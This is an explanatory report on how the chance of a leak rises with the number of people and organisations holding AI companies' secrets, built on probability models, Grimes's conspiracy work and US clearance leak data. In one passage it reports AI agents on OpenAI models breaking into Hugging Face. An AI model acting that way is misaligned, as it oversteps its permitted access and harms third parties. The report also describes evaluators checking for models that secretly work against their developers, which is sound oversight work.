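# How the Risk of a Leak Grows with the Number of Parties Who Hold Sensitive AI Information

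## What is being kept secret at an AI company, and who is now asked to share it?

Companies that train the most capable AI models keep much of what they know secret, because rivals would profit from it and criminals or foreign governments could misuse some of it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) noted that most outside assessors still worked from public information and public products. Over the following months, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to let outside organisations in to check their safety work. Officials in the United States and Europe have made arrangements that will bring in more. Each person or organisation given a secret adds some chance that it leaks. Spy agencies, stock-market regulators and corporate lawyers have dealt with that risk for decades, but the AI industry has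 little experience with it.

A recipient is a person or organisation with authorised access to a secret. A leak occurs whenever the secret reaches someone without that authorisation, whether or not the recipient intended it. Examples include an engineer taking a document to a competitor, an auditor emailing it to the wrong client, and hackers copying it from the auditor's server. An evaluator who publishes findings on terms the company accepted has not leaked them.

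### What the companies hold back

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as very large files. Someone with a copy of Claude's weights and enough suitable computers could run Claude without Anthropic's knowledge and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Companies also save checkpoints, which are versions of the weights from partway through training. An outsider can send questions to a checkpoint and read its answers without getting a copy of the weights.

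An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better. Suppose a team finds that showing a model its training problems in a certain order gives the same result with half the computing. One engineer can remember that and explain it over lunch, so insights leak in different ways than weights do. In a real case from November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis concluding that Anthropic's development was running about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic cut the explanation of what was driving the speed-up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

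Details of a model's size and training include the number of weights, the mix of data, and how many chips ran for how many weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute (the amount of processing) and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. A competitor who learned that a model had needed only a third of the expected chips would know that a cheaper method existed, even without knowing what it was. Such facts are often single figures that fit in a text message.

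A company's security arrangements, such as which staff accounts can reach the servers that hold the weights, protect its other secrets. An outside check on these arrangements creates a new secret, a list of weaknesses that is useful to a thief until someone fixes them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine protection against model theft, so a thorough auditor would hold such a list.

The last kind of secret is unpublished test results. For its November analysis, METR received scores on benchmarks (standard tests) for models that Anthropic had not yet released, along with internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Rivals would like to see such scores, and so would investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market at the time.

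Overseers, meaning the auditors, evaluators, regulators, legislators and directors who receive secrets in order to check the company, can seldom do their work without some of this material. A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the evidence on whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors is in the training records, which also contain the commercial secrets. The access Brundage and colleagues list for a full audit covers model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. They also propose four levels of assurance, with higher levels requiring deeper access. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend the next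 one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Clearances, compartments and contracts

Governments have the oldest system for deciding who may see a secret. A security clearance is a formal decision, usually made after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret in the United States. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their own task requires the particular piece of information. For the most sensitive matters, officials add a compartment, a list of named people who may discuss the secret only with each other, even if others hold clearances. A general with a Top Secret clearance can be outside a compartment that includes a junior technician.

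Private companies rely mostly on the non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises not to pass information on. The agreement gives the owner grounds to sue after a leak, if the owner finds out and can show who was responsible, but it does not physically prevent one.

AI companies have borrowed from both traditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, which would combine a small compartment with a contract. OpenAI applies a kind of need-to-know rule to conversations with evaluators from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive talk, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces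 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees. A "cleared" recipient here is one whose access a government or a company has formally approved.

### Public leaks and covert leaks

A public leak becomes openly known, usually because a journalist prints it. A covert leak goes to a rival or a foreign state, and the owner of the secret may never discover it. The obvious way to measure how leaky a group is would be to count its public leaks, since they are on record.

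Counting leaks by news stories can mislead badly. Suppose two groups of a thousand recipients are watched over the same ten years. In the first group, eight people talk to the press and two pass material to a competitor. In the second, one talks to the press and nine pass material to a competitor. Each group has produced ten leaks, but a tally of news stories makes the first look eight times as dangerous. There is also little reason to expect the two kinds of leak to rise and fall together. People who leak to newspapers generally want the public to know something, while people who leak to a competitor want money, a job or the success of another side, and they depend on nobody noticing.

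Subject matter also skews the count of known leaks. Safety failures make news and recipes for cheaper training mostly do not, so a lack of press reports about stolen recipes is weak evidence that none have been stolen. Covert leaks often come to light years later, through a defector, a prosecution or an opened archive, so recent years tend to appear to have had fewer leaks than they did. A public leak does not establish who was responsible, because journalists protect their sources and an outside auditor may be blamed for what an employee did.

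Overestimating undetected leaks is just as easy. Nobody can count them, so an anxious security officer, or a company that would rather not have inspectors, can assume any number. Estimates have to rest on the cases that eventually came out and on a judgement of how many did not.

The distinction matters for AI companies because the worry they voice is mostly about the covert kind. Two unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff might take proprietary information to rivals. The report includes no instance of an embedded evaluator having done so.

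### The outsiders gaining access in late 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems. Two companies now have them, and several other kinds of overseer have gained, or will soon gain, a claim on the companies' information:

- At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, under an arrangement that CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October.
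- At OpenAI, four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) signed agreements on 16 November for a first phase of embedded assessments, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts.
- Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.
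- Under the same accord each company is to designate an independent committee of its board of directors, which will receive reports from the internal teams and from the outside auditors.
- In Illinois, the state measure SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.
- In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act empowers the European Commission to request documents and information from the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks.

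A June 2026 executive order also encourages developers to give the United States government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The arrangements in Illinois and Europe are based on legislation, and the others on agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the White House accord as voluntary. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the accord does not limit how many firms will get access across the six companies.

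Access also varies in depth. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, has the lowest level and carries out narrow reviews. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information, and only METR has the highest level so far. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, so METR will learn much of what it knows through conversation. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organisations.

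OpenAI divides the work by topic. It offers assessors model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers, but each group gets only what its own evaluation needs. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can draw outputs from checkpoints made during that run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse what goes on inside models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor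 can read the company's internal Slack messages. That restriction keeps many casual remarks about unreleased work away from outsiders.

METR is on both companies' lists, so a single nonprofit will hold inside knowledge of two direct competitors. A leak from METR could hurt either company or reveal one's secrets to the other. Employees seldom present that risk because they normally work for one developer at a time. The companies and the evaluators have also disputed who controls what the evaluators publish, but that dispute is more about contracts than about how many people hold the information.

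### What one more recipient adds

The leak rate is the chance per year that one recipient leaks the secret, written *p* for a person and *r* for an organisation that holds a copy. The added leak risk is the increase in the total probability of a leak when one more recipient receives the secret.

Persons and organisations need separate symbols because they expose a secret in different ways. METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's machines. As long as the documents stay on those machines, what leaves the building is mainly what six people remember, and six values of *p* describe the exposure fairly well. If an auditor takes files back to its own offices, its administrators can open them and hackers can attack its servers. The auditor may also pass material to its own staff, contractors or advisers, which is onward sharing, so a company that believes it has added one recipient may have added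 thirty. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where one auditor lacks the necessary expertise.

The risk of sharing secrets with a team of six outsiders should be compared with the risk the company already runs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own employees know these secrets too, and they far outnumber the team. Six more people add little risk if they leak at about the same rate as employees, but they could add a great deal if they leak much more often or if their organisation is easier to break into than the company.

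Secrecy within a small circle also makes mistakes and wrongdoing easier to hide. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reported that the investigation, planned as a two-day visit, took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI had the records all along, but it took outsiders with access to part of them to notice what was missing.

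That is only one episode, so it can't be used to estimate a rate, but it shows why a company or a government might accept some added leak risk in exchange for a check on what insiders report. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how much each added party raises the chance of a leak, and the announcements of 2026 don't include that number.

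## How should the probability of a leak rise with the number of recipients?

Probability theory shows how the probability of a leak depends on the number of recipients, how long the information must stay secret and each recipient's leak rate, but it can't supply the actual value, which the 2026 announcements omit.

### The simplest model

Start with one recipient whose leak rate is *p*. The chance that this person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*. If a second person has the same leak rate, and neither one's behaviour affects the other's, the chance that both keep it is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For *N* people it is (1 − p)^N. Each further year repeats the test, so over *t* years they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). The probability that remains is the chance of at least one leak, *L*:

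L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

*Nt* is the number of person-years. In this model, ten people holding a secret for one year carry the same risk as one person holding it for ten. When *pNt* is well below 1, *L* is very close to *pNt* because the chance of two people both leaking is negligible, so doubling the number of recipients roughly doubles the risk. As *pNt* grows, *L* rises more slowly than *pNt*, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

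The table uses a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, chosen only for illustration, and a secret that has to be kept for five years.

| Recipients | *pNt* | Chance of at least one leak | Added leak risk of one more recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 percentage points |
| 10 | 5% | 4.9% | 0.47 percentage points |
| 100 | 50% | 39.4% | 0.30 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 500% | 99.3% | 0.003 percentage points |

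The last column comes from a formula of its own. A newcomer changes the outcome only if everyone else stays silent and the newcomer does not, so the added leak risk is

(1 − p)^(Nt) × [1 − (1 − p)^t]

The figure in the bottom row is tiny because the secret has almost certainly leaked already, so the thousand-and-first recipient adds almost nothing to *L*. This doesn't justify sharing freely, because the expected number of leaks, *pNt*, keeps rising linearly with the number of recipients. Which measure matters depends on the kind of leak. A public leak reaches everybody at once, so the first one does most of the damage and *L* is the right measure. A covert leak may reach only one rival, and a second leak to a different rival does further harm, so *pNt* is often the better guide.

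Researchers studying other kinds of concealment use the same form. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on Britain's public health service, gives a coalition of *m* members a probability (1 − ρ)^m of staying undiscovered, with ρ in place of *p*. A rise in ρ harms the largest coalitions first.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known attempt to put real numbers into such a formula concerned conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret, given how many people would have had to know. He assumed that conspirators generally try to keep the secret, that leaks are rare and independent, and that a leak by any conspirator, deliberate or accidental, exposes the conspiracy. He left out discovery by outsiders.

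His calculation has two steps. First he worked out φ, the chance that at least one of *N* people leaks within a year:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treated φ as the rate of a Poisson process, a standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. In such a process the chance of no event in *t* years is e^(−tφ), so the chance of exposure is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

For small groups this gives nearly the same answer as the simpler formula.

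Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed African American men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew that it worked. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters about it to his superiors before it became public in 1998.

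Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half, and he solved for the smallest *p* that would make this true. For *N* he used the largest plausible headcount, because a larger *N* gives a smaller *p* and he wanted figures that favoured the conspirators.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
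| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in ten thousand |

Using the lowest of these values, Grimes found that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. A conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members to keep the chance of exposure under 5% for five years, and at most 125 to keep it under 5% for a century.

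The highest estimate of *p* is about 60 times the lowest, a difference large enough to reverse an organisation's decision about whether to trust a group of middling size. If 3,000 people hold a secret for five years, the chance of a leak by Grimes's formula is about 6% at the low value of *p* and about 93% at the high one.

### The published correction

Grimes also modelled one-off events that need no upkeep, where the people who know the secret gradually die. His curve for 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40 rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. The fall is a mistake, because the curve plots the chance that a leak has happened by a given date, and that chance cannot decrease over time. Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula that holds only for a constant one. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment posted on the journal's website three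 days after publication, pointed out that the curve should not fall.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, replaced *tφ* with the integral of φ over time, which is the running total of the risk as the group changes:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The corrected curves only rise. Grimes had originally placed the 5% mark for a one-off event at around 650 people, and he revised it to around 1,328 people within ten years. His main results did not change because they assumed a group of constant size, for which the two formulas agree.

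The integral is useful beyond conspiracy theories because the number of people who hold a secret is rarely constant. It also shows that removing recipients prevents the future risk they would have added but does not undo the risk already run.

### What three exposed secrets can establish

The mathematical error was the easiest fault to fix. The estimates of *p* have more serious problems, starting with the choice of cases, since all three secrets came out. In Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math*, a video for a sceptics' website, the presenter compared this to judging toupees by the bad ones, since nobody notices a good one.

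Leaving out the secrets that never leaked can make the estimated leak rate much too high. Suppose ten secrets are each known to 1,000 people, and two leak after five years while the other eight are still safe after ten. That is two leaks in 90,000 person-years, or about 2 in 100,000. A researcher who knew only of the two that leaked would count two leaks in 10,000 person-years, a rate nine times too high. Grimes granted that relying on exposed cases might push *p* upwards, but thought that his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the fullest critique of the model, replied that nobody can know how many secrets never came out. The two errors push *p* in opposite directions, but nobody has measured either, so we don't know which is larger.

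The headcounts cause the most serious difficulty, because an exposure date fixes only the product of *p* and *N*. For PRISM, exposed after six years, the product is about 0.12 however many people knew. Grimes's 30,000 was the total staff of the NSA, and he said himself that far fewer would have known of the programme. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that it could have been hundreds or even tens. With 300 people, *p* is about 4 in 10,000, and with 30 it is about 4 in 1,000. The FBI estimate changes in the same way. Grimes used 500 for the forensic staff, but the Bureau had only 28 dedicated hair analysts, and if only they knew, *p* was about 4.4 in 1,000.

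A low *p* does no harm if it is applied to people counted in the same loose way, but it misleads when applied to a group counted strictly. Suppose that 300 people at the NSA really knew about PRISM, and an AI company applies the published *p* of 4.09 in a million to six embedded evaluators who all know its secrets. The company would put the yearly risk at about 0.0025%, when the same evidence, counted properly, gives about 0.25%.

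Critics of Grimes's work on conspiracy theories argued that he made the opposite mistake and counted too many people. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objected that he treated everyone at NASA as part of the supposed hoax, though a large operation may have only a few people who understand its purpose. Hagen thought a few hundred might have been enough. At Grimes's low value of *p*, cutting the number from 411,000 to 400 increases the time needed to reach a 95% chance of exposure from under four years to about 1,800. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, did the same calculation for 100 people and got roughly 7,327 years, with only about a 4% chance of exposure in the first century. The model therefore does not rule out a small conspiracy.

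Even an exact headcount would leave *p* very uncertain, because each case contributes a single date. If a secret lasted six years and exposure follows a Poisson process, the usual 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance of exposure runs from about 0.4% to about 60%. Grimes narrows this range only by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached one half when the secret came out, which would be wrong for a secret exposed early through bad luck. In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none. That is fair for an exploratory paper, but such uncertain estimates are little help to anyone deciding whom to trust.

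The three cases are also an odd sample. Robbins noted that all are American, that two come from law enforcement or security agencies, where secrecy is part of the job, and that none involves a group of ten or twenty. Tuskegee was hardly a secret in the ordinary sense, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals while keeping the truth from the patients. How long it lasted is also disputed. Grimes counted from 1947, when in his view withholding penicillin made the study unethical, but Hagen argued that the doctors had deceived the men since 1932. Counting from 1932 gives 40 years and lowers the estimate of *p* from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

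### Exposure is different from a leak

Grimes's *p* measures how often a leak exposes a secret, so it misses leaks that failed to do so, including several in his own cases. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the firm was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who worked at the agency, also disclosed relevant information. These disclosures had little effect until Snowden produced documents. Buxtun also tried several times before he exposed the Tuskegee study.

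Grimes's figures probably understate the leaks that matter to an AI company, even if they are right about exposure. If the public believes only one leak in five, the true leak rate is five times the rate of exposure. A covert leak doesn't depend on public belief at all, because a competitor can test a stolen training method on its own computers.

Dentith pointed out a further mismatch, which is that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators but had each come across something others were doing. Hagen accepted this but noted that all three worked inside or for the institutions concerned. So *N* should include everyone in a position to come across the secret, such as the administrator of the server that holds it, as well as the people on the official list.

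### The limit on the yearly rate

Grimes's formula has one more defect, which shows only with very large groups. φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, but a large enough group might produce leaks at a Poisson rate of five a year. With φ capped at 1, the formula's chance of keeping a secret for a year never falls below e^(−1), or about 37%. At the low value of *p*, a million conspirators would reach that floor, while the simple formula gives them a chance of less than 2%.

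The ceiling also prevents the formula from giving a 95% chance of exposure in less than about three years, however large the conspiracy. Grimes's times for his biggest conspiracies are all between 3.15 and 3.70 years, so they mostly reflect this minimum. The simple formula would give about 1.8 years for the faked moon landing.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the model with weeks as the unit of time, setting *p* at 7.69 in a hundred million per week, or about 4 in a million per year. It found that a plot among drug companies with some 887,000 employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The yearly version of Grimes's formula, with the same people and the same annual *p*, would give about 160 weeks. The difference comes entirely from the unit of time. The simple formula gives practically the same answer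 in weeks as in years.

Grimes again varied *p* by two orders of magnitude and concluded that only small groups with a low *p* could last. Hagen, his harshest critic, also accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal. Their dispute therefore doesn't change the general shape of the curve, but the values of *p* have to come from groups of recorded size, such as holders of security clearances. The simple formula needs four changes before it fits how real secrets are shared.

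### Recipients with different leak rates

People differ in how well they keep secrets. If each recipient has a leak rate of their own, the formula becomes

L = 1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)]^t

and for small risks this is close to *t* times the sum of the individual rates. A single bad risk can dominate the sum. Take 100 recipients, 99 of whom have a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 while the last has a rate of 1 in 20. The chance of a leak in a year is 5.9%. Removing fifty of the reliable ones lowers it by about half a percentage point, whereas removing the unreliable one brings it down to 1%. Cutting numbers is a poor substitute for choosing people well, if anyone can tell in advance who the bad risk is.

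Differences between people also affect how the risk grows over time. Suppose that one person in a thousand leaks any secret within a year of receiving it and the other 999 never leak. The first-year leak rate would be the same if everyone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year. But if ten people hold a secret for ten years, the chance of a leak is 9.5% when everyone is equally risky. It is only 1% when one person in a thousand carries all the risk, because anyone who was going to leak would have done so in the first year. Replacing all ten people every year would expose the secret to a hundred different people and raise the chance back to 9.5%.

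Real groups presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, since a trustworthy person can run into debt or fall out with an employer. But to the extent that leaking depends on character, a stable team is safer than a rotating one with the same number of seats.

### Organisations that hold a copy

If *M* organisations also hold copies, each with a leak rate *r*, then

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) × (1 − r)^(Mt)

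Here *r* covers only leaks that come from the copy itself, such as a break-in or a misdirected file. Leaks by staff who know the secret are already counted in *p*, so including them in *r* as well would overstate the risk.

Suppose *p*, the yearly chance that one person leaks, is 1 in 1,000, and *r*, the yearly chance of a leak from one organisation's copy, is 2%. Both figures are invented. Six people who work on the owner's machines and take no copy away add a risk of 0.6% a year. If their organisation also holds a copy, the risk is 2.6%, mostly from the copy. Thirty recipients at one organisation with one copy add a risk of 4.9%, but the same thirty spread over five organisations, each with its own copy, add 12.3%. An owner who tracks only the number of named people would miss this difference.

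### Shared causes

The simple formula assumes that recipients leak independently of one another, but some causes act on many people at once. A round of redundancies may embitter a whole department, and a newspaper chasing a story will telephone everyone on the list. An analyst can allow for this by calculating the probability of a leak separately for each kind of year, such as years with and without redundancies, and averaging the results, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

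If 100 recipients each have an average leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.5%. Suppose instead that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, and everyone's rate is 1 in 100 in the other year. Each person's average rate and the expected number of leaks stay the same, but the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year falls to 6.3%. In the bad year, that chance is 63%, and there is a fair chance that two or more people leak.

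Correlation of this kind therefore means that the independent formula slightly overstates the chance of any leak and understates the damage when one happens. It also makes the leak rate harder to measure. Someone who watched this group for three calm years would have recorded no leaks and might have concluded that the true rate was close to zero. Adding recipients from the same department does little harm in calm years and most of its harm in the year when the owner is least able to withstand it.

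### Onward sharing

The last amendment concerns *N* itself, which onward sharing can raise without the owner's knowledge. When *N* changes over time, the exponent in the simple formula is the total number of person-years:

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(person-years)

Ten recipients who tell nobody else accumulate 50 person-years in five years. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person-year, the chance of a leak is 4.9%. If the number of holders instead grows by half each year (10, 15, 22, 33, 50), they accumulate 130 person-years and the chance rises to 12.2%.

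Grimes's 2021 model includes growth of this sort. In it, a hypothetical COVID-19 hoax confined to public health bodies with about 53,000 staff took 171 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure. Including researchers, who numbered 383 at first but increased as scientists published more papers on the virus, cut the time to 50 weeks. By then, his growth curve implies, there would have been about 310,000 researchers. His headcounts are open to all the objections above, but the comparison shows how quickly a small, growing group can overtake a large, fixed one.

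Staff turnover has a similar effect, even when the team stays the same size, because people who leave still remember what they learned. If an assessment team of six replaces two members a year, then over five years 14 people will have learned the secret, with a total of 50 person-years of exposure, compared with 30 for a team that never changes. Departures lower the risk only as the knowledge becomes outdated or is forgotten.

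At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, one more person adds about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a leak in the first year. If that person passes the material to a firm where thirty people read it, the probability rises by about 3 percentage points, not counting the risk from the firm's own copy.

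## How often do people with security clearances leak or spy?

Estimating *p* for the leak formula requires data on a group of known size, and the best candidate is US security clearance holders. The government publishes their number, Pentagon researchers have catalogued Americans who spied, and the Justice Department has released yearly counts of suspected leaks. Dividing the yearly number of offenders by the number of clearance holders gives a leak rate per cleared person per year.

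### The known spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon office, keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people who first did so between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime. PERSEREC also includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if the evidence of espionage was clear.

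When they began, 138 of the 209 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets, and 16 passed unclassified information, which can also be a crime under US law. A rate for cleared people should count only the 138.

| Began spying | All offenders | Held a clearance at the start | Cleared offenders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
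| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 1.4 |

These figures include failed attempts. The authorities stopped 39% of the 1980s offenders before they passed anything on. Many of that decade's offenders were young enlisted servicemen who wanted money.

The figure for 1990–2015 is probably too low, because some recent spies will not be publicly known yet. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer whom Cuba recruited in 1983, did not become publicly known as a spy until 2013.

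Later work does not give a better count of cleared people who leaked or spied. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identifies 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019, but he includes people who spied on private companies, which does not require a clearance. Prosecutions have continued. ClearanceJobs (2026), a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reviews cases from 2025, including one in which Russia's access to data on the Abrams tank depended on a single insider.

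### The people who hold clearances

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, reports the number of clearance holders to Congress. It counted 4,917,751 in October 2012, the third official count ever made, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million by the 2019 fiscal year, according to ClearanceJobs (2021).

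Those 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information, but only 2.9 million were "in access", meaning that they could currently see it. The other 1.3 million had passed the vetting but had no current access. People in access also differ greatly in what they see, and many handle little that a newspaper or a foreign government would want.

The count of clearance holders also has weaknesses. Nobody has a reliable total for the Cold War, when the number may at times have been higher than in 2012. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that more than 60% of the clearance-process data it reviewed was unreliable. The errors it describes in detail concern how long vetting took, so the headcounts may be more reliable.

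### Leaks that agencies report

Only seven of the cases in Herbig's data are leaks to the public, all from the most recent period. She discusses Edward Snowden separately because no court has tried him. Better evidence on public leaks comes from "crimes reports", the formal notices agencies send to the Justice Department when they believe someone has disclosed classified information without authorization.

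Agencies made 278 referrals of leaks for criminal investigation between 2009 and 2015, about 40 a year, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The federation regards these figures as a fair guide to the number of separate leaks reported each year. The number was 18 in 2015 and 37 or 38 in 2016, then jumped to 120 in 2017. It fell to 88 in 2018 and 71 in 2019, and was 55 in the first three quarters of 2020, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021).

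These reports seldom lead investigators to the leaker. Agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but indicted none. Referrals surged under President Trump but led to only eight prosecutions for leaks to the press, about as many as under President Obama. A count of convictions would therefore badly understate the number of public leaks.

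Referrals also understate the number of leaks, because agencies choose what to report and pursue. In 2000 testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Attorney General Janet Reno told the Senate Intelligence Committee that her department received about 50 crimes reports a year, but that agencies usually requested investigations of only the 20 to 25 most damaging leaks. Herbig mentions counts that put the true number of leaks in the hundreds a year, many of them from officials who wanted to test a policy or shape its reception. Steven Aftergood of the federation told Euronews (2019) that some leaks of the Trump years were "right out of the oval office".

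### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate divides the number of detected spies or reported leaks alone by the number of people who were eligible. For covert leaks, that is 1.4 cleared offenders a year (the 1990–2015 figure) among 4.2 million people. For public leaks, it is 40 referrals a year among the 4.9 million people eligible in 2012, the middle of the period the referrals cover.

The high estimate allows generously for cases the figures miss. For spying, it assumes ten actual spies for each of the five cleared offenders known per year in the 1980s, which gives 50 a year. For public leaks, it assumes five leaks for each of the record 120 referrals in 2017, which gives 600. Both multipliers are guesses, though the second is consistent with claims of hundreds of leaks a year. The high estimate also divides by only the 1.36 million people who held Top Secret clearances at the start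 of the 2016 fiscal year, as a proxy for the number who see something valuable.

| Kind of leak | Estimate | Cases per year | People | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Low | 1.4 | 4.2 million | 0.3 in a million |
| Covert | High | 50 | 1.36 million | 37 in a million |
| Public | Low | 40 | 4.9 million | 8 in a million |
| Public | High | 600 | 1.36 million | 440 in a million |

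Adding the two kinds gives a total leak rate of about 8 to 480 in a million (roughly 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 2,100). Grimes's highest value of *p* is inside this range, and his two lower values are just below it. Even the low estimate could be slightly too high, since one person may be responsible for several of the reported leaks.

Most of the total comes from public leaks, partly because covert leaks are harder to detect. If there were 100 spies for each known one instead of ten, the high estimate for covert leaks would be 370 in a million, close to the high estimate for public leaks.

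These rates also describe the chance that a person leaks something in a year, not the chance that they leak a particular secret. An analyst who reads thousands of documents might leak only one, so the leak rate for any single document would be far lower. The two chances would be closer for someone who holds only a few secrets, as an evaluator working on one model might.

### Who leaks, and for how long

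Of the known spies in the 1990–2015 group, 59% volunteered, usually by first contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 who were recruited, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. Watching for approaches from foreign agents is therefore not enough to protect information shared with a list of recipients, because the recipient often makes the first contact.

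Money was the only or main motive for 63% of spies who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began after 1990. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, rose from 18% to about 35%. Resentment, usually over treatment at work, accounted for another 15% of the recent group. Herbig warns that assigning motives is subjective, and many offenders had several. Of the 50 recent offenders whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, though some of them were caught before being paid or never asked for money.

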